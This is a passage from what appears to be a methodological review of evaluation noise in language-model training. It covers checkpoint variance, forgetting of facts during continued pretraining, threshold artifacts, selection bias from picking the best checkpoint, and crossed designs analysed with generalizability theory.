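| Jeopardy | 1.6% | 0.4% | 23.7 | 8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2.4% | 0.6% | 4.9 | 2.7 |

The larger model's scores were less noisy on all four benchmarks, but the signal-to-noise ratios didn't improve, because the models it was compared with also had closer scores. On TriviaQA, the signal fell from 41% to 6%.

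### Do noisy checkpoints predict other kinds of variation?

Retraining a model is the direct way to find out how much its score depends on chance. Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with a billion parameters that differed only in their random initial weights, and ten that differed only in the order of the training data. They averaged the last 20 checkpoints of each run and calculated the standard deviation between runs. They also measured noise over a whole run with a quantity called total variation:

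total variation = (1/T) Σₜ |u(t) − u(t−1)| − (1/T) (u(T) − u(0))

The second term subtracts the net improvement, so a score that only rises has a total variation of zero. For the scores 20, 23, 22 and 25, the absolute changes add up to 7 points and the net gain is 5, so the total variation is (7 − 5)/3, or 2/3 of a point.

Benchmarks with noisy final checkpoints also tended to be noisy in these other ways. The R² between final-checkpoint noise and each other kind was 0.82 for initial weights, 0.86 for data order and 0.95 for the whole run. R² is the share of the variation between benchmarks that a straight-line fit explains. Final-checkpoint noise can therefore indicate which benchmarks are likely to vary most between runs. But a high R² doesn't mean the two kinds of noise are equal in size, since one could consistently be twice the other.

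Averaging scores over the last several checkpoints improved predictions a little. Heineman and colleagues used small models trained on 25 collections of text to predict which collections would produce better large models. Averaging checkpoints of both small and large models raised the share of pairs of collections ranked correctly from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average score over all 30 benchmarks. The share rose less on the trivia tests, from 83.5% to 84.6% for TriviaQA and from 84.4% to 85.0% for Jeopardy. When they predicted the score of a 13-billion-parameter model, averaging reduced the error on 20 of the 30 benchmarks but slightly increased it on TriviaQA.

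### What carries over to knowledge probes

None of these benchmarks is a template-based knowledge probe, so the 1.7-point range shouldn't serve as an error bar for BEAR or LAMA. The measures and the argument for averaging apply to any score calculated at several checkpoints.

A continuous score may also help. For the 1-billion-parameter models, Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 27.9 to 61.8 on TriviaQA and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC-Challenge. But bits per byte is calculated without the wrong answers, so it can improve just because a model gets better at writing plausible sentences. A ranking probe could instead record the difference in log-likelihood between the true statement and the most likely false one, which can shrink before the answer changes.

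Other evidence suggests that checkpoint noise affects factual questions. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested seven models trained on Japanese, English and computer code. Over the final fifth of training, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, scored 57.9% on question answering, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and 50.7% on multiple-choice questions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The standard deviations include any improvement during that period, so they may overstate the noise. Answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong well after early training.

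Nishida and colleagues compared models of different sizes in three categories of test and found that larger models were not consistently more stable. The fall in noise from the 1.5-billion to the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model may therefore not apply to other model families or tests.

Scores on a probe can still show a clear trend. In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) tracked a small Hindi model during training on ten tests, including one that hides an entity in a sentence and offers four candidates for it. The score on this test rose consistently, with only minor fluctuations, while scores on a film-review test tended to fall. They measured the trend by the rank correlation between score and training step, and the fluctuations by the average absolute change from one checkpoint to the next.

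### Do all relations rise at the same time?

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) probed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model at 40 checkpoints, 5,000 steps apart, and once more at the end of training. They used 160 facts from ten relations and checked whether the first token of the model's answer was correct. Seven relations form a "location" group with 113 facts, although it also includes official languages and the sports that athletes play. For the other three relations, with 47 facts, the answers are the names of authors, film directors and company heads.

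| | Location group | Name group |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 113 | 47 |
| First reaches 80% acc@1 | Step 25,000 | Step 70,000 |
| Average mentions per entity | About 92,000 | About 2,000 |

Scores rose at different times for different relations. The official-language relation reached 100% by step 20,000, while film directors were the slowest of the name relations to enter the model's top ten answers. From about step 65,000, the right name was usually in the top ten even when it wasn't first. Comparing the two groups at step 25,000 would therefore have shown a large gap, mostly because one group's scores rose later.

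Hakimi and colleagues suggest that names took longer because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places. Their counts also show that each entity in the location group appears about 46 times as often as each one in the name group. The study can't separate these explanations from any effect of the relation itself.

Acc@1 also fluctuated more for names, but some of that is expected because the group is smaller. If every fact flipped independently and equally often, the average over 47 facts would fluctuate about √(113/47), or 1.6, times as much as the average over 113. In a relation with 12 facts, one changed answer moves the score by more than 8 points.

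The choice of facts also limits the conclusions. Hakimi and colleagues kept only facts that the finished model answered correctly with a probability above 75%, using the best of ten templates for each relation. Every curve therefore ends high, and the set excludes any fact that the model learned and then permanently lost. The measured timing of learning applies only to these templates, since the model may recall a fact in one question format before another.

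### How fact frequency affects the trend

Christoph and colleagues examined frequency more directly. They trained eight models, small and medium versions of four architectures, on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They saved 42 checkpoints per model, 3,650 steps apart. They counted a fact as seen whenever its subject and object appeared in the same sentence.

By the end of training, the models got 28.0% to 34.4% of BEAR's facts right. Accuracy was 26.2% to 32.7% on facts seen fewer than 1,024 times and 79.4% to 88.7% on more frequent facts. Larger models did better on the rarer facts but not reliably on the frequent ones. The overall averages imply that only about 3% of BEAR's facts, or roughly 240, are in the frequent group, so a 3-point difference in that group amounts to about seven facts.

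Christoph and colleagues modelled the probability of a correct answer as a function of x, the number of times the model had seen the fact:

F(x) = 1 − ( L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α )

L₀ is the error that remains however often a fact appears, and x₀ affects the starting level. The estimates for all models together are L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88. Each model has its own α, and a higher α means the model gains more from repeated exposure. For the medium Llama model, α is 0.120, so the formula gives 12% for a fact the model has never seen, 34% after 10 sightings and 39% after 20.

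The 12% for unseen facts is above BEAR's chance level of 4.7%, either because the counting method missed some mentions or because models can make educated guesses. The curve fits frequent facts poorly. It gives 62% at 1,024 sightings and 71% at 10,000, but the medium Llama model got 85.4% of the facts in the frequent group right.

At each checkpoint, Christoph and colleagues grouped facts by how often they had appeared in the training data so far. Accuracy within the low-frequency groups levelled off fairly early, but the overall score can keep rising because facts move into higher-frequency groups as training continues. Scores may also be steadier late in training partly because the training schedule gradually reduced the size of the weight updates towards zero.

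*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar frequency effect in OLMo, where the link between how often a fact occurs and whether the model recalls it appears early in training and then strengthens.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained models on Wikipedia and recorded which entities appeared in each training step. The models both learned and forgot frequent facts more as training proceeded, perhaps partly because a model can only forget a fact that it once got right. The patterns also differed between relations. Christoph and colleagues report results by frequency but not by relation, so their study can't show whether scores on two relations would rise together if their facts were equally common.

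### Measuring trend and noise with neighbouring checkpoints

To separate trend from noise, researchers can probe a series of neighbouring checkpoints with the same facts, templates, answer options and scoring rule. If the probe sentences changed as well, their effect would mix with that of training. A straight line fitted to the scores gives the trend, and the scatter around the line gives the noise:

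u(t) = a + bt + e(t), with residual standard deviation s = √( Σ e(t)² / (n − 2) )

Suppose a model gets these scores on 1,000 facts at six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40.2% | 41.0% | 40.1% | 41.5% | 40.9% | 42.1% |
| Fitted line | 40.2% | 40.5% | 40.8% | 41.1% | 41.4% | 41.7% |

The fitted line rises by 0.30 points per checkpoint, and the residual standard deviation is 0.57 points. The standard deviation of the six scores themselves is 0.76 points, which overstates the noise because it includes the trend. The last two scores differ by 1.2 points, four times the fitted rise. Six checkpoints aren't enough to establish the trend, since the 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from about −0.1 to 0.7 points per checkpoint.

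More checkpoints also give a better estimate of the noise. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation estimated from five checkpoints can easily be anywhere from 35% to 167% of the true value. With 20 checkpoints, the range is about 69% to 131%. Heineman and colleagues found that 20 checkpoints estimated the noise on TriviaQA to within 20% in 99% of trials. The 99% figure is optimistic because they drew the 20 from the same 30 checkpoints that they used to define the correct value. With independent checkpoints, it would be about 78%.

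Checkpoints shouldn't be only a few steps apart, because they would be almost the same model and make the noise look too small. If they are too far apart, the true trend may curve, and fitting a straight line would add the curve to the noise estimate. A plot of the residuals can reveal both problems. Researchers should also fit a separate line for each relation, because fast and slow relations can average out to a misleadingly smooth curve. They should start a new line when the training text changes, as in continued pretraining.

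The average also needs a count of flips beside it. In the example, the model gets 12 more facts right at checkpoint 6 than at checkpoint 5. It may have gained 12 and lost none, or gained 62 and lost 50. In the second case, the standard error for two models tested on the same facts is about 1.1 points, so a 1.2-point rise could easily be due to chance. Longer sequences of answers show which changes last, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

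| Answers at six checkpoints | Flips per step | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | Stable |
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0.2 | Learned |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0.2 | Lost |
| 1 0 1 1 0 1 | 0.8 | Unstable |

"Flips per step" is the number of changes divided by the number of steps between checkpoints. Nishida and colleagues use the same calculation for individual questions and call the average the mean total variation. If a model gets a fact wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next five, the fact was probably not forgotten in any lasting sense.

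Nishida and colleagues reduced flips by averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints or by taking a vote across them for each answer. Averaging weights creates a new model, which tended to score higher than the original checkpoints. Averaging the scores and reporting the residual standard deviation better describes the original run.

### Why one run isn't enough

All checkpoints of a run share the same initial weights and order of training data. If these happened to favour the facts in a probe, every checkpoint would benefit:

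score(run, checkpoint) = trend + run effect + checkpoint noise

The run effect raises or lowers a run's whole fitted line by a constant, so it doesn't appear in the residuals. If the run effect has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs and the checkpoint noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, averaging 20 independent checkpoints reduces the noise to 0.13 points but leaves the run effect unchanged. The difference between the averages of two runs of the same design would still have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. The run effect may also grow or shrink during training, which would make the slope differ between runs too.

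Christoph and colleagues trained each of their models once. The small GPT-2, xLSTM and Mamba2 models scored 28.0%, 28.1% and 28.6%, and their order could easily change if they were trained again. Repeated runs would also show whether the models learn the same facts each time.

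## Do scores settle during continued pretraining?

A model can already answer many of a probe's questions before continued pretraining begins, so further training can make it forget facts as well as learn new ones. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) tested BERT on LAMA's questions before and after further training and found that it always forgot some facts. The forgetting rate was 35% for a version trained to rank search results and 53% for one trained to answer questions. They compared only the start and end of training, so we can't tell from their results whether the scores had settled. Later studies probe many checkpoints during training and reach different conclusions.

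### Ten passes over updated Wikipedia pages

In January 2026, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi posted *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, which probes models after every epoch (a full pass over the training text). They chose 100 entities, 50 people and 50 places, from the Wikipedia part of OLMo's pretraining data. Half of each group appear very often in that data, and the other half appear less often, though still in at least 1,000 documents each. For each entity, they took its main Wikipedia page and the 99 other pages that mention it most. After removing duplicates, they had 9,171 documents, which they replaced with newer revisions.

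GPT-4o drafted questions from the main pages, and the researchers reviewed them by hand and kept ten per entity. The model answers the same questions after every epoch and always picks its most probable next token, so the same weights would give the same answers. The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's response, and extra words don't lower it. For example, if the correct answer is "Emmanuel Macron", the response "Macron" gets 50%.

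An entity's recall, r(t), is the average score on its ten questions after epoch t. A threshold of 60% decides how the study labels the entity:

| Label | Epoch t − 1 | Epoch t |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | r below 60% | r at least 60% |
| Retained | r at least 60% | r at least 60% |
| Forgotten | r at least 60% | r below 60% |

Mousavi and colleagues trained chat versions of OLMo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B for ten epochs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The next table gives average recall over all 100 entities, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the training text, so lower is better.

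| Epoch | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 52% | 30% |
| 2 | 45% (8.28) | 52% (7.16) | 35% (11.66) |
| 4 | 41% (8.05) | 48% (6.54) | 40% (11.06) |
| 6 | 39% (7.89) | 51% (6.12) | 40% (10.73) |
| 8 | 38% (7.76) | 51% (5.80) | 40% (10.49) |
| 10 | 35% (7.65) | 51% (5.56) | 40% (10.30) |

Perplexity fell throughout for all three models, but recall fell for one, rose for another and ended almost where it began for the third. Someone who chose OLMo's checkpoint by perplexity would have picked epoch 10, which has the lowest recall in the table. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a poor guide to when to stop training, and these results support that conclusion well.

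They also tried four variants of the training. One puts tags around names, and another leaves out the documents of entities that reached 60% in the previous epoch. The other two penalise drift in the model's predictions, one relative to the original model and the other relative to the previous epoch. OLMo's best result, 49% at epoch 2, came with the previous-epoch penalty, but recall was back to 42% by epoch 10. With the original-model penalty, recall stayed within two points of its starting value for all three models, so this variant prevented most learning as well as most forgetting.

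### How a threshold turns noise into learning and forgetting

Llama 1B's recall was 40% at epochs 4, 6, 8 and 10, but individual entities kept changing labels. At epochs 6, 8 and 10, about a quarter of the entities that had been above the threshold one epoch earlier (16 of 63 cases) dropped below it. Mousavi and colleagues infer that the model keeps learning facts and then overwriting them. But an entity close to the threshold can also change label without the model learning or losing anything.

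Suppose that an entity has a fixed true rate p, and that each epoch redraws ten independent yes-or-no answers, each correct with probability p. The entity counts as known if at least six answers are correct, which has probability

q = Σₖ₌₆¹⁰ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

An entity's label changes between two epochs if the entity passes in one and fails in the other. If q is its chance of passing in each epoch, the chance of a change is 2q(1 − q). At a true rate of 60%, q is 0.633 and the chance of a change is 46%, so the label would change four or five times in ten epochs.

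| True rate | Chance of at least 6 correct | Chance of a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 9% |
| 40% | 17% | 28% |
| 50% | 38% | 47% |
| 60% | 63% | 46% |
| 70% | 85% | 26% |
| 80% | 97% | 6% |

Real labels should be steadier than those in this illustration, because the study used fixed questions and graded recall, and a model's answers at neighbouring epochs are far from independent. Still, a small change can relabel an entity at the threshold. If its recall is exactly 60% and one answer shrinks from "Emmanuel Macron" to "Macron", recall drops to 55% and the entity counts as forgotten.

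Many entities probably lie close to the threshold. When Mousavi and colleagues gave OLMo the right Wikipedia page along with each question, its recall was only 64% for the frequent entities and 61% for the rarer ones, and 42 of the 100 entities reached 60%. With 100 questions per entity, the label of an entity with a true rate of 50% would change only 6% of the time in the calculation above, but the label of an entity at exactly 60% would still change half the time.

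A steady true rate of 65% would make a quarter of known entities drop out at each epoch, as happened with Llama 1B. The match is weak evidence because the calculation exaggerates the noise, but it does mean that counts of acquired and forgotten entities aren't enough on their own to distinguish overwriting from small fluctuations. Repeating the training with other random seeds would help, because chance would be an unlikely explanation if the same entities dropped out at the same epochs in every run. The study reports no repeated runs.

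OLMo's losses are harder to explain as noise. The number of entities above the threshold fell from 27 at epoch 2 to 25, 21, 17 and finally 13, whereas chance alone would move entities across the threshold in both directions. A broad loss of ability doesn't explain the decline either, because OLMo's average on two general tests stayed between 54% and 56% over the same epochs.

The threshold also affects the comparison between frequent and rarer entities. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that models learn little about the rarer ones. But at each model's best checkpoint, the two groups had gained almost the same amount:

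| Model | Frequent entities | Rarer entities |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% to 56% | 33% to 42% |
| Llama 8B | 60% to 63% | 44% to 47% |
| Llama 1B | 38% to 50% | 22% to 33% |

An entity whose recall rises from 22% to 33% never reaches the threshold to count as acquired, although it gains about as much as one that rises from 50% to 61%. Frequency mattered more in some runs, such as OLMo with plain LoRA, which had gained 6 points on frequent entities and 2 on rarer ones by epoch 2. Average recall by group shows this difference without a threshold.

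### A longer run and the model's circuits

To test whether more training would stabilise factual recall, Mousavi and colleagues trained Llama 1B for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages. Recall rose from 30% to a peak of 37% to 38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to between 20% and 23%. The drop is much too large for the threshold to explain.

The drop in scores may not be purely a loss of facts. The model's average on the two general tests fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs. One test has four options per question and the other has three, so guessing would give about 29%. The researchers had trained a chat model on plain text without the markers that normally frame a conversation, and it may have become worse at answering questions of any kind. A ranking probe such as BEAR could help separate these explanations, because it doesn't require the model to follow an instruction.

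Mousavi and colleagues also traced the circuit behind Llama 1B's answers, meaning the 50,000 internal connections that most affect them. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Overlap with the original circuit dropped sharply after the first epoch and kept falling. The circuits' own accuracy rose and fell from epoch to epoch, much like the model's recall. The researchers suggest that facts don't last because the circuit keeps changing.

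Five runs of the circuit analysis gave almost identical results, so the method itself adds little noise. But all the circuits come from one template, "The name of the current head of state of X is", with 16 countries. The circuits are also cut off at 50,000 connections, so a connection just above the cutoff can drop out after a small change in strength. The list of correct answers includes Karol Nawrocki for Poland and Catherine Connolly for Ireland, who both took office later in 2025, but the study says it downloaded the documents on 2 January 2025. If that date is right, the model can't have learned these two answers from the documents. The analysis shows that the circuits changed a lot, but it doesn't establish that the changes caused the forgetting.

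### Runs that level off

A clinical study from November 2026 found much steadier scores. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen chat models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. They saved 18 checkpoints per model and averaged each checkpoint's weights with the original model's to preserve the ability to follow instructions. They measured medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions. To assess the quality of longer answers, they used GPT-5-mini to compare each checkpoint's responses to 216 prompts with the original model's.

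To find out when each score levelled off, they fitted the curve

y(x) = y₀ + (A − y₀)(1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the number of training tokens, y₀ is the starting score, A is the level the curve approaches, and τ determines how quickly it gets there. The score has made 90% of its total gain when x = τ ln 10, or about 2.3τ. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for the preference scores and 3.5 billion for knowledge. For a model with exactly these two values, knowledge would have made only about 67% of its gain when the preference score had made 90% of its own, so stopping training at that point would be too early for knowledge.

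The estimates of when scores level off are imprecise. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the 95% interval for knowledge runs from 3.8 to 13.7 billion tokens, and the upper bound is past the end of the training run. Preference scores levelled off earlier than knowledge scores in five of the six models that allowed a comparison (p = 0.06). Doll and colleagues excluded the other two models because their knowledge scores barely moved relative to the noise. The fitted curve can't rise and then fall, so it is useful for timing a plateau but can't test whether facts are lost after a peak.

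*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, from September 2026, also reports plateaus. Six models were trained on web text collected after their original training data ended, and tested with questions from daily news. Scores for the two models tracked during training, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, levelled off within the first third. Gemma 3 1B scored the same after about seven passes over 6 billion tokens as after one. Repetition alone therefore doesn't necessarily lower scores, although 9,171 Wikipedia pages are a far smaller collection to repeat.

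Individual answers changed much more than the averages. These are the results for true-or-false questions about events after each model's original cutoff:

| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | +12.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | +1.9 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | −1.1 points |

Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict on 30% of the questions for a gain of less than two points. Some of these changes must be guesses that came out differently. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many to expect. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. With accuracies a before and b after, the share of questions that go from right to wrong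 by chance is

(1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

Two models that guess on every true-or-false question would show 25% "forgetting" and 25% "learning". A model with 60% accuracy both times would show 16% of each by chance, more than the 14.2% that Llama 3.1 8B lost. Like the threshold calculation, this formula overestimates the noise if a model tends to repeat its guesses. Harmon and colleagues subtract the chance share from the measured share, so in that case they can also remove some real forgetting.

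Guessing could also partly explain why, across 191 training set-ups in the September study, those with more new correct answers also had more new errors. The fitted line implies about 0.6 additional new errors for each additional new correct answer. The researchers attribute this pattern to new facts displacing old ones in the same weights. But chance changes go in both directions equally, so a set-up that changes more guesses would show more of both.

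The September study did repeat some training. When it retrained two models, their scores on recent events differed by 1.5 and 1.2 points from the first run. The average gain over all six models was 4.3 points, so a single run is enough to detect the larger gains, such as OLMo 2 7B's 9 points, but not the smallest ones. (These scores are F1 averaged over the possible answers, so they differ slightly from the accuracies in the table.)

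### Moving around an end point

A score can keep moving even after a model has finished learning. Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, worked out how the weights of a simple one-layer model change as it learns facts. The weights approach an end point that depends on the training text, then fluctuate around it. For a single weight with constant settings, their equation reduces to

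e(t + 1) = (1 − c) e(t) + ε(t)

where e is the distance from the end point, c is the share of that distance the model closes in each step, and ε is a random push from the examples in that step. If c is 0.1, about 10% of the original distance remains after 22 steps. The pushes never stop, so the weight keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or 2.3 times that of a single push.

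Smaller training steps reduce these fluctuations. Both the clinical study and the September study decreased the step size during training, so some of their plateaus may come from smaller steps and not only from the models having learned what they could.

In this theory, a model trained only on new text ends up with only the new facts, however many it had learned before. Penalising changes to important weights slows the forgetting but has almost no effect on which facts the model finally retains. Replay, which mixes in some of the old text, does change which facts it retains. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained small multi-layer models on biographies of 120,000 invented people. Their equation allows the penalty to preserve old facts, but they argue that this effect is negligible because some weights will always count as unimportant.

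Replay may explain why the September study found so little net forgetting. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in its training text were new, and earlier crawls had already visited the rest. Five of its six models improved on questions about older events. The theory is harder to compare with the Wikipedia study, where a penalty on the model's predictions, rather than its weights, kept recall almost constant. Ten epochs may also be too few to tell slow forgetting from none.

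Wang and colleagues also trained models with 160 and 500 million parameters on real facts, using five random seeds. The error bars on average accuracy were between 0.05 and 0.32 points. If results for larger models are as reproducible, a 10-point fall like OLMo's would be far larger than the variation between seeds.

### Repeated and varied statements

The wording of the training text can determine whether a model retains a new fact. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time. For some facts, they repeated the same statement in two formats, while for others they used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

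Answers were graded both leniently and strictly. For example, one fact is that an invented metal, Zorvathine, melts when it gets colder than −10 °C, and the model has to say whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Lenient grading accepts an answer that only restates the fact, while strict grading requires the conclusion that the vessel would melt. After training on repeated statements, lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 points higher than strict accuracy. After training on varied examples, it was only 3 to 4 points higher.

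After training on twenty facts in sequence, models trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen under strict grading, compared with 46% for models trained on varied examples. For a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. To find out which part of the training mattered, O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, changing the form of the training separately for the first fact and the later ten. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after all the training.

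| Original fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the original fact by 37.6 points (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3). The form of the original fact made no clear difference. A drop in a probe score may therefore depend more on the later training data than on how well the model had learned the fact.

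Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, so some of the benefit of varied examples could come from changing the weights less. The varied examples still lowered accuracy on a set of unrelated questions, from 81.0% to 62.3% after twenty facts.

A model can also start failing questions about a fact long before the fact's probability returns to its old level. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every strict question about a fact, but a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. Most of its wrong answers contained material from facts it had learned later. As with the 60% threshold, the label "forgotten" can overstate the underlying change.

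These results are consistent with the Wikipedia study's finding that new facts can be short-lived. But O'Neill and colleagues never repeated earlier facts later in training, whereas the Wikipedia study trained its models on the same pages in every epoch. Repeated wording might have contributed to the collapse over 100 epochs, since that run used only one page per entity, but no one has tested this by rewriting the pages for each pass.

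### Choosing where to stop

If scores peak at different times, a common stopping point favours the models that happen to peak there. In this invented example, both models reach the same best score:

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 36% | 33% |
| Model B | 34% | 38% | 40% |

A leads B by 6 points at step 100 but trails it by 7 at step 300. The same problem arose with Contrastive-Probe, where the best number of steps differed between models.

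Taking each model's best checkpoint avoids this problem but tends to overstate the score. Neighbouring checkpoints' scores differ partly by chance, as they do at the end of ordinary pretraining, so the highest score is likely to be one that chance has raised. If six checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, the best score is on average 1.27s too high, or 1.9 points when s = 1.5 points. The excess is 0.56s for two checkpoints and 1.54s for ten. If the noise has correlation ρ between checkpoints, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so at a correlation of 0.5 the best of six is about 0.9s too high.

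This bias affects the small gain that the Wikipedia study reports for Llama 8B. The best checkpoint, from epoch 9 of the run with a penalty for drifting from the previous epoch, scored 3 points above the starting score. If all ten checkpoints of that run were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 1 point, about half of this gain would come from picking the best one. The same bias can arise when researchers choose training settings. The September study reports the best of two to nine learning rates per model. If the rates were chosen using the same questions as the reported scores, models with more rates tried had an advantage.

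Researchers should choose the checkpoint on one set of facts and report its score on another. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* gives similar advice for learning rates. All questions about an entity should go into the same set, because a model that gets one right is more likely to get the others right. Both sets should also have the same mix of relations, or the best checkpoint for one may be wrong for the other. Researchers comparing models should choose from the same number of checkpoints for each.

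Testing on held-out facts removes the part of the excess that comes from the particular questions, but it can't show whether a second training run would peak at the same step. This doesn't matter if the aim is to release that one checkpoint, because the released model keeps any chance advantage in its weights. But supporting a claim that a model should train for two epochs requires repeated runs, with the epoch chosen in one run and tested in another.

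Researchers should also publish the score at every checkpoint on both sets of facts, with the chosen checkpoint marked. Readers can then see whether the peak spans several checkpoints or only one, and whether another stopping point would change which model scores highest. For OLMo in the Wikipedia study, readers given only the final score would have seen a loss of 6 points and missed the earlier gain of 4.

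## How can one study separate the sources of variation?

Most of the studies so far changed the wording, the relation or the checkpoint and kept everything else fixed. Such comparisons measure one source of variation at a time, but they can't show how the sources combine. In this invented example, a researcher starts with an early checkpoint and template A:

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
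| Early checkpoint | 40% | 30% |
| Late checkpoint | 45% | 25% |

Changing only the checkpoint raises the score by 5 points, and changing only the template lowers it by 10. Adding the two changes predicts 35% for the late checkpoint with template B, but the actual score is 25%, because further training raises the score with template A and lowers it with template B. A researcher who never tested the late checkpoint with template B would report only the gain.

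*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports an interaction of this kind. Gringras tested language models directly and through scaffolds, which are programs that pass a question to a model in several steps. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, a scaffold that splits up each question changed the average score by only 0.2 points. But it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

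### A crossed design

In a crossed design, researchers test every combination of conditions. They test each checkpoint on the same relations, facts and templates, and put every fact into every template of its relation. Relations can't share templates, because "X is the capital of Y" makes no sense for a person's birthplace, so facts and templates are crossed only within each relation.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a study of prompt sensitivity, instead uses a nested design, in which each question has its own set of altered versions. This design measures how much answers vary between versions of a question, but it can't separate a wording that is difficult for every fact from one that is difficult for a single fact. The distinction matters for knowledge probes, where all facts of a relation usually share a template.

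If the probe needs adaptation sentences, researchers can draw several sets, tune a fresh copy of every checkpoint on each set, and test all the copies on the same questions. Meng and colleagues changed the sentences and the random seed together. Repeating the tuning on one set with different seeds would separate the two effects.

These designs grow quickly. Twenty relations with five templates and 100 facts each require 10,000 answers per checkpoint, or 100,000 for ten checkpoints. Using five adaptation sets would raise the total to 500,000. A pilot study can be much smaller, but it needs at least two templates per relation, because with only one, researchers can't tell whether an unusual change comes from the relation or from its template.

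### The score as a sum of effects

Let y be 100 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that its average is a percentage. For fact f and template t of relation r at checkpoint c,

y = μ + relation + fact + template + fact × template + checkpoint + relation × checkpoint + fact × checkpoint + template × checkpoint + e

Here μ is the overall average and "×" marks an interaction. The other terms are deviations that average to zero.

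| Term | Example | Cancels between two checkpoints? |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Birthplaces are harder than capitals at every checkpoint | Yes |
| Fact | The capital of France is easier than that of Bhutan | Yes |
| Template | One wording gives low scores for all capitals | Yes |
| Fact × template | A wording causes errors for Uganda but not for France | Yes |
| Checkpoint | The later checkpoint is better at everything | No, this is the change of interest |
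| Relation × checkpoint | Capitals improve more than birthplaces | No |
| Fact × checkpoint | The model learns the capital of Bhutan in every wording | No |
| Template × checkpoint | Capitals improve more with one wording than with another | No |
| e | One fact changes in one wording only | No |

Each kind of term has its own variance component. Some components can be large without affecting a comparison of checkpoints. BERT-large's scores had a spread of about 26 points across ParaRel's relations, but a relation that is equally hard at both checkpoints doesn't affect the difference between them. Only the interactions with the checkpoint make the average change uncertain.

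The last term combines the three-way interaction with random variation in the answers. A ranking probe gives the same answers every time it tests the same weights, so its last term contains only the interaction. A probe with adaptation sentences also needs a term for the set of sentences and terms for that set's interactions with relations, facts, templates and checkpoints.

### Generalizability theory

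Generalizability theory uses variance components to predict how precise other designs would be. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. A generalizability study, or G-study, first estimates the components from crossed data. A decision study, or D-study, then calculates how much the error would shrink with more relations, templates or facts.

The theory also provides a reliability coefficient for rankings:

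G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

The error variance includes the variance from each interaction that could change the models' order, divided by the number of conditions that interaction is averaged over. A reliability coefficient near 1 means new test conditions would give nearly the same ranking, and one near 0 means the ranking would largely depend on the conditions.

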